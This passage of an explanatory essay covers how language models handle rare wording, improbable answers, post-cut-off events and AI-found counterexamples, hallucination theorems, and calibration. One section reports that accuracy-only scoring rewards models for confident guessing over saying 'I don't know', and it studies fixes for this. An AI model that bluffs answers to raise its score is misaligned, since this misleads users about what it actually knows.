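Unusual wording also affects the answers a model gives. For *Adam's Law*, Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rewrite school mathematics problems in more common and less common words. They kept a problem only if three annotators agreed that all versions meant the same. DeepSeek-V3 solved 71.5 percent of the problems with the common wording and 63.6 percent with the rare wording. The scores were 68.7 and 60.7 percent for GPT-4o-mini, and 88.8 and 80.5 percent for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.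 The instructions for the rare versions asked for "less common, more complex words", so complexity may account for part of the gap. The situations described can't explain the gap, because they were the same in all versions.

### Improbable answers

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues had found a related effect in the first generation of widely used chatbots. They argued that training on next-word prediction would affect performance even on tasks unrelated to prediction. They expected accuracy to depend on how common the task is in text, how probable the correct answer is and, to a lesser degree, how probable the input is.

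Their main example is a cipher that moves each letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. Internet forums often hide spoilers with a shift of 13, known as rot-13, while other shifts are rare. To vary how probable the answers were, the researchers started with a hundred sentences from a news site. They replaced some words with unlikely ones to make less probable sentences, such as "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", then shuffled the words in those sentences to make the least probable ones. These are some of the results for GPT-4.

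| Task | What differs | More probable or common | Less probable or common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing the order of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding in rot-13 | The input | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | The version of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |

GPT-4 was given a sentence in which each letter had been shifted 12 places in the alphabet, instead of 13, and had to decode it. The correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

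Bayes' rule explains why the answer's probability can matter in a task with exactly one right answer:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong sentence, so the second can't change the result. A trained network estimates the first factor imperfectly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives the coded message a probability of 0.9 if the original is the sentence about dogs, and 0.0001 if the original is "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" If the two sentences have text probabilities of 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁵, the products are 9 × 10⁻²¹ and 10⁻¹⁹. The product for the wrong sentence is about 11 times larger, although the evidence from the cipher favours the right one by 9,000 to 1. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a network's errors should look as if it carried out this calculation, not that it does so.

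A year later, the same five researchers tested OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports large improvements on rare versions of tasks. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first (99.9 against 100 percent), but it used far more reasoning tokens on the second letters. Its accuracy on the cipher still depended on the probability of the answer, ranging from 47 percent for the least probable sentences to 92 percent for the most probable.

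On easy tasks such as counting letters, reasoning now removes nearly all errors. In 2023, GPT-4 miscounted 29 letters as 30, a number more common in text. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, a paper from 2026, includes a letter-counting test of six models. They were right in 80.3 percent of replies without reasoning and 99.3 percent with a high level of it, and two Claude models made no errors in either setting. The high level left only 20 errors in 3,000 replies, so the frequency of the answer can't make much difference there. Harder tasks could still show an effect of frequency, as they did with o1. That model sorted ordinary word lists equally well in alphabetical and reverse order, but did worse in reverse order when every word began with the same letter.

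### Unfamiliar rules

Changing the rules of a task is another way to move away from familiar text. Adding 27 and 62 normally gives 89, but in base 9, where each place is worth nine times the one to its right, it gives 100. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) compared standard tasks with counterfactual versions like this. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), which summarises the study, treats each task as a function of an input x and a set of assumptions about the world, w. The counterfactual version keeps the same kind of input but changes w.

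The study covered eleven tasks and models including GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2. In most cases, the models did better than chance on the counterfactual versions but substantially worse than on the standard ones, even when prompted to reason step by step. A separate check tested whether the models had understood the changed assumption. GPT-4 usually passed, so misunderstanding the instructions does not explain its lower scores. According to the study, the models often relied on narrow procedures that did not transfer well.

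*Better Think Thrice* (2026) attributes this weakness to the training data. In its account, the data contain only outcomes under actual conditions, and a model has to work out what would happen under changed ones. This is a useful idealisation, but real training text also includes novels, thought experiments and lessons on number bases. It usually lacks the particular combination of a changed rule and a given problem.

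More recent tests use programming languages, which have exact rules and allow automatic checking. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five models the same 80 problems in ordinary languages and in five that programmers invented mostly as curiosities. Programs in one of these consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, listed 684,596 projects under Python and between 11 and 2,028 under each of the unusual languages. The best models solved every problem in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2 percent in the unusual languages, even with the documentation in the prompt.

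Lack of training text can't be the whole explanation, because the inventors designed these languages to be hard. Brainfuck has over twenty times as many GitHub projects as Befunge-98, yet the best result was 6.2 percent in Brainfuck and 11.2 percent in Befunge-98. If scarcity alone explained the results, Brainfuck should have the higher score.

By June 2026, a follow-up by Sharma, Thorat and Chopra had found much larger differences between systems. They tested six coding agents, which can run programs and revise them, on four of the languages. Vaughan (2026) reports in *The Metaprogramming Reflex* that the agents' scores had a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points on a standard programming benchmark and 36 points in the unusual languages. With six scores, a standard deviation of 36 means the best agent scored at least 65 points above the worst, so it must have solved well over half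 of the problems.

The project's page, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming*, attributes the strong results to tools and feedback. The better agents tried things, observed what happened and worked out how the language behaved. Some used metaprogramming, which means writing a program that produces the required program. The first program can be in a language the agent has seen often. More attempts and more output helped the strong agents but made little difference to the weak ones, so feedback was useful only to agents that could turn it into a strategy.

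### True events that a model denies

Every model has a training cut-off, a date after which it has no training text. The model has no information about later events unless the user or a web search provides it.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939. A couple of days later, Cook asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample appeared (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, 2026). Claude replied that "no counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture has been found" and asked for a source.

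Missing information is enough to explain this reply. Its mistake was to present what was known at the cut-off as what was known in July 2026. It described the problem as open, mathematicians as divided and a counterexample as something that would be a major result, so it did not treat a counterexample as impossible.

In a second case, the user had supplied the information. In *One Tiny Map*, Aragon describes telling an AI about the counterexample. The AI politely refused to believe it, saying that the problem was famously open and that people constantly claim to have proved such things. This can be a reasonable judgment about how far to trust a report. Suppose one in a thousand such claims is right. The odds against a new one are then 999 to 1, but checking the counterexample can reverse them. If a correct counterexample always passes the check and a wrong one passes by mistake once in 10,000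 times, the odds after a pass are about 10 to 1 that the counterexample is correct.

So neither conversation shows a model judging that the event could not happen. In one, the model lacked a fact, and in the other, it assigned a low probability to an event that had been correctly reported. Two anecdotes also can't show how often models respond like this. An experiment could separate the causes by telling a model about dull and surprising events from after its training cut-off. If the model only lacks information, it should say it has no record of either kind. If it rejects the surprising reports more often, it is also judging their plausibility.

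Models can also accept such news and build on it. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) describes telling ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro in one sentence that the Jacobian conjecture had been disproved, then asking whether a related conjecture might therefore have a small counterexample. ChatGPT produced one in four variables without further human help, and Claude Fable 5 then found one in three.

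### A formula that nobody had written

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that take a point in n-dimensional space to another point by means of polynomials. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches volume near each point. If it is never zero, the map is locally invertible, meaning that two points close together never land on the same spot. The conjecture said that a map whose determinant is a constant other than zero must also be invertible as a whole, with an inverse made of polynomials. Alpöge's counterexample in three dimensions is

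F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

Its determinant is −2 everywhere. But the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the result doesn't determine the starting point.

The mathematician Terence Tao explained the example on his blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). He calls it extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. The determinant of a map of this degree would normally contain about 1,300 terms besides the constant, and all of them have to cancel. The map's three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. Tao then derives the map by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which makes most of these cancellations unsurprising. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any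 of them can serve as the linear polynomial, so the map sends three points to the same place.

In May 2026 an AI model also went beyond anything in its training text when it disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), it drew on methods from a neighbouring part of number theory that specialists in the problem did not usually use. The methods were in the literature, but nobody had applied them to this problem.

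### How reasoning and checking reach improbable text

Before any reasoning, the text probability of a formula like Alpöge's is tiny. If it takes 100 tokens and each has an average (geometric mean) probability of 0.3, to use invented numbers, the whole has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵³. After a page of algebra that leads up to it, each token might have a probability of 0.99, and the whole would have a probability of 0.37. The overall chance of an answer is a sum over all the lines of reasoning that the model might write first:

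P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question, reasoning)

The difficulty is then to find the right reasoning. If a model finds it once in 10,000 attempts, the chance of finding it at least once in 30,000 attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. But this is useful only if something can pick out the few right answers from thousands of wrong ones. Mathematics and programming are well suited to this because a computer can check the answers.

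Reinforcement learning improves the chances of a rare discovery before the search starts. It can only reinforce what a model samples, as Zucchet and colleagues note, but each step of a long argument may be common enough to sample even if the whole argument is rare. If an argument needs twenty right choices and a model makes each with probability 0.5, it completes the argument about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises each probability to 0.9, the model succeeds 12 percent of the time.

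*Pierce-Birkhoff conjecture is false* (2026) describes one such search. The conjecture concerns functions made of polynomial pieces. Several GPT and Claude models looked for proofs and counterexamples in parallel, ran code and reviewed one another's arguments. Some reviews started from a fresh context so that earlier mistakes would not carry over. People advised on which research targets mattered. An attempt to prove a positive result produced a criterion for counterexamples, which the search then used.

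Less is public about how Alpöge and Fable found their map. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* cites a mathematician who cautions that it took more than a one-line prompt. In *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, a user tries to make the model repeat the discovery by giving it strong hints, including to work in three dimensions and to look for a map that sends three points to the same point. Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, shows in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that very elementary mathematics can lead to a counterexample. But he already knew that one existed, which nobody had known in the previous decades.

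Counterexamples suit this method especially well because a single case is enough to refute a general claim, while a proof has to cover every case. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) lists ten notable conjectures that AI reportedly disproved in 2026. It also mentions a claimed disproof of the Connes rigidity conjecture that apparently fails because the AI used an object that the conjecture excludes. Fluent mathematical text can contain such an error without looking any less probable. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used the proof checker Isabelle to confirm the calculation for the Jacobian map, and other computer checks appeared on the day of the announcement.

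### What the discoveries imply about raw probabilities

These results refute the idea that a language model can produce only what people have already written, but they don't show that a sentence's text probability indicates whether what it describes is possible. Before the reasoning began, the correct formula was very improbable as text, and so were countless formulas that fail. Replacing the first 4 in Alpöge's map with a 5 gives a formula that still looks like ordinary algebra. But its determinant is −2 at (0, 0, 0) and −108 at (1, 1, 0), so it is not a counterexample, whatever its text probability. A direct test would compare a model's text probabilities for the two versions before it had done any reasoning.

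Mathematics also differs from the cases of ice, snow and fire. The Jacobian conjecture was already false in 1939, and only what people had written about it changed in July 2026. A well-trained base model from before that date should have continued "The Jacobian conjecture is" with "open" or "unsolved", because that is how people described it. Its probabilities would have accurately reflected what people wrote but given no sign that a counterexample existed.

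Checking a model's answer usually takes more work outside mathematics and programming. A model can propose an unusual way to chill a drink and calculate how much heat it would remove, but the calculation is only as accurate as its assumptions about the materials. If nobody has described how those materials behave together, someone has to test the method.

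## What probability should a model give to statements it has never seen?

A model can derive a formula that nobody has written down, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times when Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, was born, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

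For any person there are 365 statements of the form "X was born on 3 July", ignoring leap years. All are grammatical and plausible, but only one is true. If the training text gives the date, a model can learn it. Otherwise nothing in the text favours the true statement over the other 364. The model still has to give such statements some probability, because new text will contain some of them. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) worked out roughly how much, and proved that a model that gets this amount right must produce plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations, at a certain minimum rate.

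### How much has the sample missed?

Suppose a researcher collects 10,000 mentions of facts from a body of text, and 2,000 of them state a fact that occurs only once in the collection. The Good–Turing estimate is then that about 2,000/10,000, or 20 percent, of future mentions will state a fact that the collection lacks. I. J. Good published the method, which originated with Alan Turing, in 1953. It estimates the missing mass, which is the total probability of the facts that never appeared in the sample.

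This works because a mention removed at random from the collection can stand in for the next one to arrive. It is new compared with the other 9,999 only if its fact occurs nowhere else, which is true of 2,000 of the 10,000 mentions. By a bound that Kalai and Vempala derive from earlier work, the estimate has a 99 percent chance of being within about 7 percentage points of the truth for 10,000 mentions, and within 0.7 points for a million.

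The facts seen once indicate how much the sample has left out, although they are not missing themselves and a model may remember every one of them. The missing mass counts mentions rather than facts, so a fact that nobody writes down adds nothing to it.

Kalai and Vempala think that even a collection the size of the web probably contains many facts that appear only once. The minutes of public meetings, for example, contain many unremarkable facts that appear nowhere else, and engineers remove duplicates from training text. When a few items are very common and most are rare, the share of items that occur once often stays about the same as the collection grows.

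### The theorem

Kalai and Vempala make four assumptions:

- Each document states at most one fact.
- Everything in the training text is true.
- Among plausible statements, falsehoods greatly outnumber facts.
- The training text gives no clue to which unseen statements are true, so all of them are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in text. Kalai and Vempala call this regularity.

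The model then writes without a prompt. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

share of false statements ≥ M − C − 3e⁻ˢ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

Here n is the number of training documents, and M is the number of facts seen exactly once, divided by n. C is the model's miscalibration. The third term accounts for new statements that happen to be true, where e⁻ˢ is the highest possible ratio of facts to falsehoods. The last term accounts for error in the Good–Turing estimate.

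With a million documents, M = 0.2, 100,000 falsehoods for every fact, perfect calibration and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.200 − 0.003 − 0.006 = 0.191. This means there is a 99 percent chance that at least 19.1 percent of what the model writes is false.

Calibration usually means that confidence matches truth, so it should rain on about 30 percent of the days when a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala instead compare a model's probabilities with how often statements appear in the text's source. If a model is calibrated in this sense, then among the statements it produces with a probability of one in a million, each makes up, on average, one in a million of the statements in the source. A model that matched the text exactly would state Einstein's birthday far more often than a village clerk's, even though both are equally true.

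This definition adds up the probabilities of all the wordings of a statement, so synonyms don't affect it. A model can also easily satisfy it without being useful, because it would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every plausible statement the same probability.

To illustrate the proof, suppose the sample of 10,000 mentions contains 4,000 different facts, and that there are another 10 million plausible statements, of which 5,000 are true.

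1. By the Good–Turing estimate, unseen facts make up about 20 percent of future mentions.
2. A calibrated model must therefore put at least about 20 percent of its probability on unseen statements. It may give the same probability to a group of statements that differ in frequency, which can move some probability from unseen statements to seen ones. But the seen statements are too few for this to make much difference.
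3. Nothing distinguishes the 5,000 unseen facts from the other unseen statements. However the model divides its 20 percent, the expected share that falls on facts is 5,000 in 10 million, or 0.05 percent.
4. Almost all of the 20 percent therefore falls on falsehoods. A standard inequality (Markov's) turns this statement about averages into one that holds with high probability, which is why δ appears in the third term.

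If this model writes 10,000 statements, at least about 2,000 will be new, and about one in 2,000 of the new ones will be true. The next 10,000 statements by human writers will also include about 2,000 new facts, all true. The model can match how often people state new facts, but it cannot predict which facts they will state.

The bound cannot be much higher. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that divides the share M evenly among the unseen statements and the rest evenly among the seen ones. With high probability this model is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate never exceeds M.

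### Birthdays, capitals and sums

The theorem covers arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, but arithmetic follows rules. Perhaps nobody had ever written that 17 is less than 124,398, but a model that has learned how numbers work can tell this statement from a false one. The regularity assumption then fails, so there is no statistical reason for the model to make mistakes. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was also new and true, and a calculation could distinguish it from formulas that are not counterexamples.

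The share of facts that appear only once in the training text also varies by kind of fact, and Kalai and Vempala show that the bound applies to each kind separately. The text mentions the capital of nearly every country many times, so the bound for capitals is about zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Models have often invented books and articles, but the theorem doesn't explain this, because the titles of real ones appear repeatedly in catalogues, reference lists and CVs. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store so many titles.

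Birthdays, the standard example, fit the first version of the theorem poorly. Each true date has only 364 false alternatives, so with δ = 0.01 the third term is 0.82, which more than cancels an M of 0.2.

### Adding questions and "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues removed this problem with a second theorem. It covers answers to questions, and it allows the training text to contain any number of replies such as "I don't know". The bound on errors is now

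S − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − C

where S is the share of the N training examples whose question receives an answer only once, and E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays E is 364, and with 100 million examples the second and third terms together come to only 0.02. If S is 20 percent, a calibrated model will give a wrong answer at least 18 percent of the time. Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem, because the model also has to reproduce the cases in which people do answer.

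The same paper derives a more general result by using text probability as a test of truth. A statement passes if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is now the number of plausible falsehoods. Half the statements in the test are true ones drawn from the text, and the other half are random falsehoods. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × (share misclassified) − V/E − C

where V is the number of valid statements, and C is the difference between the total probability that the model and the text give to statements that pass.

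The proof treats falsehoods that pass and true statements that fail separately. Each falsehood that passes adds more than 1/E to the model's error rate but only 1/(2E) to the share misclassified. For true statements that fail, the proof relies on calibration. A calibrated model gives the failing statements the same total probability as the text does. It can give the true ones at most V/E in total, so the rest of that probability goes to falsehoods.

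For an unknown birthday, a model might give each date a probability of 1/365. That is below 1/364, so every date fails the test, including the right one, and the test misclassifies half the statements. The bound on the model's error rate is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent, almost exactly the true rate of 364/365.

Training on text pushes C towards zero. If the model gave the passing statements too much or too little total probability, the cross-entropy loss could be lowered by multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor and then rescaling all probabilities to add up to one. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment can't have this error at a minimum of the loss.

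### Tests on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began by training simple models, which predict each item in a record from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. Miscalibration also rose. The theorem subtracts miscalibration from M, so a false-record rate below M is consistent with the bound.

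They then fine-tuned two small versions each of T5 and GPT-2 on invented biographies, repeating some training examples to miscalibrate the models on purpose. The paper introduces calibration in the everyday sense, but it measures calibration using Kalai and Vempala's definition. When 28 percent of the facts appeared once in the training data, repeating 5 percent of the examples ten times near the end of training lowered the smaller T5's hallucination rate by about 40 percent. The model's recall of facts when prompted stayed about the same, but would have kept improving with ordinary training.

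In the GPT-2 models, repetition at the end of training increased hallucination, while repetition at the start lowered it by 8 to 10 percent. The theorem doesn't predict these differences. It only gives a lower bound, so a miscalibrated model may hallucinate less but doesn't have to.

Miao and Kearns think repetition works by moving probability towards facts the model has learned with confidence. That would reduce false statements without teaching the model which unseen statements are true. They also warn that a model might bring up the repeated facts too often.

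### Any step beyond the training text

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that under Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, a model can avoid hallucination by giving up calibration only if it also stops saying anything new. They call the total probability that a model gives to statements outside its training text the innovation rate. Because all the training text is true in this framework, every hallucination is an innovation. Conversely, if there are at most K facts and U unseen statements, a model with any innovation has a probability of at least 1 − K/U of hallucinating at a nonzero rate. In the example with 9,000 facts and 10 million unseen statements, that probability is at least 99.91 percent.

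That result adds little for neural language models. The softmax gives every string a positive probability, so these models always innovate, and Kalai and Vempala had already noted that such models must hallucinate at some rate, however small. Das and Srivastava's result about the rate is more useful. It shows that, with probability 1 − δ, at least a fraction 1 − K/(δU) of a model's new statements are false. In the same example, with δ = 0.01, that fraction is at least 91 percent.

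They also argue that no strategy avoids this. A model that spreads its probability over many unseen statements puts most of it on falsehoods, because so few of those statements are true. If it instead concentrates its probability on one statement, it has no basis for choosing the right one and will almost certainly be wrong.

Neither bound depends on the amount of training text. More text can reduce the number of missing facts, but it doesn't improve the model's remaining guesses.

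The framework defines a fact as anything that the source of the training text could contain, and has no independent notion of truth. As Das and Srivastava explain, a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. This would include true statements that Wikipedia leaves out.

Das and Srivastava's main experiment used simple word-count models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The researchers and four language models judged whether each output could be a review, and the share that failed closely followed the innovation rate. But the judges were not assessing truth, and word-count models often produce nonsense when they depart from their data. A current chatbot can write any number of new and convincing reviews, so its failure rate would probably not follow its innovation rate. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether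 the relationship extends to modern models.

### What could be true and what is true

Kalai and Vempala illustrate the difference between predicting and asserting with a sentence that begins "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday" and then gives a reason. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna" is useful, because the person typing knows which is right. If a model writes the whole sentence by itself, the sentence is almost certainly false, even if the model gave every word the same probability as the keyboard did.

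So the probabilities need not be at fault. If a model asked for a stranger's birthday divides its probability evenly among 365 dates and gives very little to 31 June, which is not a date, it accurately represents what a reader of its training text could know. Sampling then picks one of the 365. That works for a reader who wants a date to use in a novel, but a reader who takes it as the stranger's actual birthday will be misled 364 times out of 365.

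For arbitrary facts, such as a person's birthday, a well-trained model's text probabilities can be a good guide to which answers are possible without giving any information about which one is true. The sentence "She was born on 3 July" looks the same whether the date is known or made up, so the model's output needs some other signal to distinguish the two.

### Can a model simply abstain?

The most direct reply to the theorem is that a model can say "I don't know". Kalai and Vempala accept this and write that their result does not mean that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe a program that answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated in their sense, because people keep stating facts that are not in its database.

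A base model is unlikely to admit ignorance in the middle of a sentence, because people rarely write "She was born on" unless they know the date. Kalai and Vempala make a similar point about prompts that have no true completion.

Post-training can teach a model to abstain, but the usual scoring discourages it. A right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, so a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proposes stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), which is 50 percent for a penalty of 1 and 90 percent for a penalty of 9.

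The paper tested four leading models from 2025 on 4,326 short factual questions. In one condition, each model answered twice and withheld its answer if it judged the two replies inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the paper's scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
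| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed more wrong answers than right ones in every model, so the models' replies contained information about which answers were guesses. But it also lowered accuracy, so the models would look worse in a ranking by accuracy. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved the results at every penalty, including zero, where the model used it to choose the better of its two answers. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 even though the questions stated the penalty, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

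Engineers can also train models to abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a partial reward for answering "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

### Search and the assumptions

A model can also look up facts. Kalai and Vempala note that even a database of only the training text could help with facts such as book titles, which a model has seen but may not have stored reliably. Das and Srivastava treat a model with a search tool as one that has seen a larger collection of text, which can include a birthday given in an obituary. Their argument then applies to whatever that collection lacks, such as a birthday that nobody has published.

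Of the assumptions, regularity fits real text least well. Unseen statements are rarely all equally likely. For example, someone who ate at the same café every day last month probably ate there last Tuesday too. Kalai and Vempala also prove a version in which some unseen statements can be up to r times as likely as the average, which multiplies the third term by r. In the earlier example, r = 10 raises that term from 0.003 to 0.03 and leaves a bound of about 16 percent, while r = 100 raises it to 0.3 and leaves no useful bound.

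Facts also overlap in ways the theorem doesn't account for. If Wilkins had lunch at Salumeria on Tuesday, then she has eaten there at some point. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that such complications might lower the minimum rate of hallucination. Errors in the training text, however, would tend to raise the actual rate.

The theorem is also about calibration, and a model can predict text well without being calibrated. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a model that writes only the word "yay" 99 percent of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model. It hallucinates less than 1 percent of the time, and its loss per document is at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, higher than the ordinary model's. That is a small increase next to the 37 bits of surprisal in the five-word sentence about the teacher and the laptop. In practice, further training would still remove the "yay", because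 training favors even small reductions in loss.

Researchers can't easily check how far this applies to a commercial model, because measuring C would require adding up the probabilities of all the ways to word each statement and knowing how often each statement occurs in the source of the training text. They can measure more familiar kinds of calibration, which compare a model's confidence with how often its answers are right.

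## When do a model's probabilities match how often its answers are right?

In its usual sense, calibration means that answers are right as often as the confidence in them suggests. Formally, for every level of confidence c,

P(the answer is right | confidence = c) = c

where the confidence is the probability of the answer that the model ranks highest. Unlike the calibration in Kalai and Vempala's theorem, this kind compares a model with an answer key, so it holds only relative to a set of questions.

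Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 70 questions on well-known subjects and 30 on obscure ones.

| Confidence | All questions | Well-known subjects | Obscure subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 of 20 right (50%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| 70% | 21 of 30 right (70%) | 17 of 20 (85%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| 90% | 45 of 50 right (90%) | 40 of 40 (100%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |

A model can be perfectly calibrated across a whole set of questions but right only half the time when it gives 90 percent confidence to an answer on an obscure subject. Similarly, it can be calibrated on trivia while its confidence about rare events is a very poor guide to how often it is right.

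Researchers often summarise such a table by the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of questions at each confidence level. Here the error is 0 for the whole set and 0.3 for the obscure subjects.

A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't help anyone tell which answers to doubt. This model gets 76 of the 100 questions right, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every answer 76 percent confidence. A measure called AUROC shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

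### From tokens to meanings

Calibration is easiest to measure on multiple-choice questions, where a model's confidence is the probability of a single token such as "B". Base models are usually well calibrated on these questions. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 included calibration plots for such questions and showed that post-training made calibration worse. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* that the report did not analyse how the probabilities themselves had changed.

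Free answers are harder, because wordings such as "Paris" and "It's Paris" divide the probability of a single answer between them. One solution is to sample many answers and group them by meaning. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues popularised in *Nature* in 2024, measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

H = −Σ p(group) × log₂ p(group)

If seven of ten answers mean Paris, two mean Rome and one means Berlin, the entropy is 1.16 bits. If all ten mean Paris, it is 0.

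Entropy can't be compared directly with a share of right answers, so *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses the share of answers in the largest group, which is 70 percent in the first case. A model is semantically calibrated if, among questions where the largest group has 70 percent of the answers, that group is right about 70 percent of the time.

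The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including models from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. The questions came from two sets on trivia and other facts and two on mathematics. The prompts asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, in mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought) before the answer. Another language model grouped the answers where simple text matching wasn't enough.

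### Why training should produce semantic calibration

The training loss does not mention groups of answers, so it isn't obvious why their shares should match accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it by considering a model that is badly calibrated. Suppose that whenever the largest group has 70 percent of the probability, it is right only 60 percent of the time. One could then multiply the probability of every string in that group by 6/7 and of every other string by 4/3. The group's share falls to 60 percent, and the average loss on these questions changes by

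−0.6 ln(6/7) − 0.4 ln(4/3) ≈ −0.023

A model can make this improvement without learning new facts about the world. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no reweighting of this kind would lower its loss on those questions. They then argue that training should already have made any such change that the network could easily learn. This second claim is an assumption, though earlier work partly supports it.

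A real model writes one token at a time, so it can't reweight whole answers directly. To get the same effect, it has to multiply the probability of each possible next token by

w × g + (1 − g)

and rescale the results to add up to one. Here w is the weight of the largest group relative to the rest (6/7 divided by 4/3, or about 0.64), and g is the chance that an answer continuing with this token will end up in that group. If the largest group is "Paris", g is 1 for the token "Paris" and 0 for "Rome", which gives factors of 0.64 and 1. An answer that begins with "It's" could still name either city. If g is 0.7 there, the factor is 0.75.

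The network must therefore estimate what its answer will mean before writing it. From this, Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a base model should be semantically calibrated if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed across different meanings. It doesn't need to identify the correct meaning.

They tested the condition on five Qwen2.5 base models by training a small add-on to predict, immediately after a school mathematics question, how the model's final answers would be distributed. Calibration was good where these predictions were accurate. It was poor mainly where the model normally reasoned before answering, because the add-on had to predict the result of reasoning that had not happened yet.

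### What post-training and reasoning change

In more than 650 evaluations, nearly all the base models that answered immediately were well calibrated, whether the answer was a word or a sentence. Larger models were not better calibrated than small ones. A model with under a billion parameters gets fewer answers right, but its answers also vary more, so its confidence is lower.

Post-training and reasoning often broke the match between a model's probabilities and how often its answers were right. The table gives calibration errors for three Qwen3 models on a set of mostly competition-level mathematics problems. The errors are a smoothed version of the expected calibration error, where 0 is perfect.

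| | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, short answer | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
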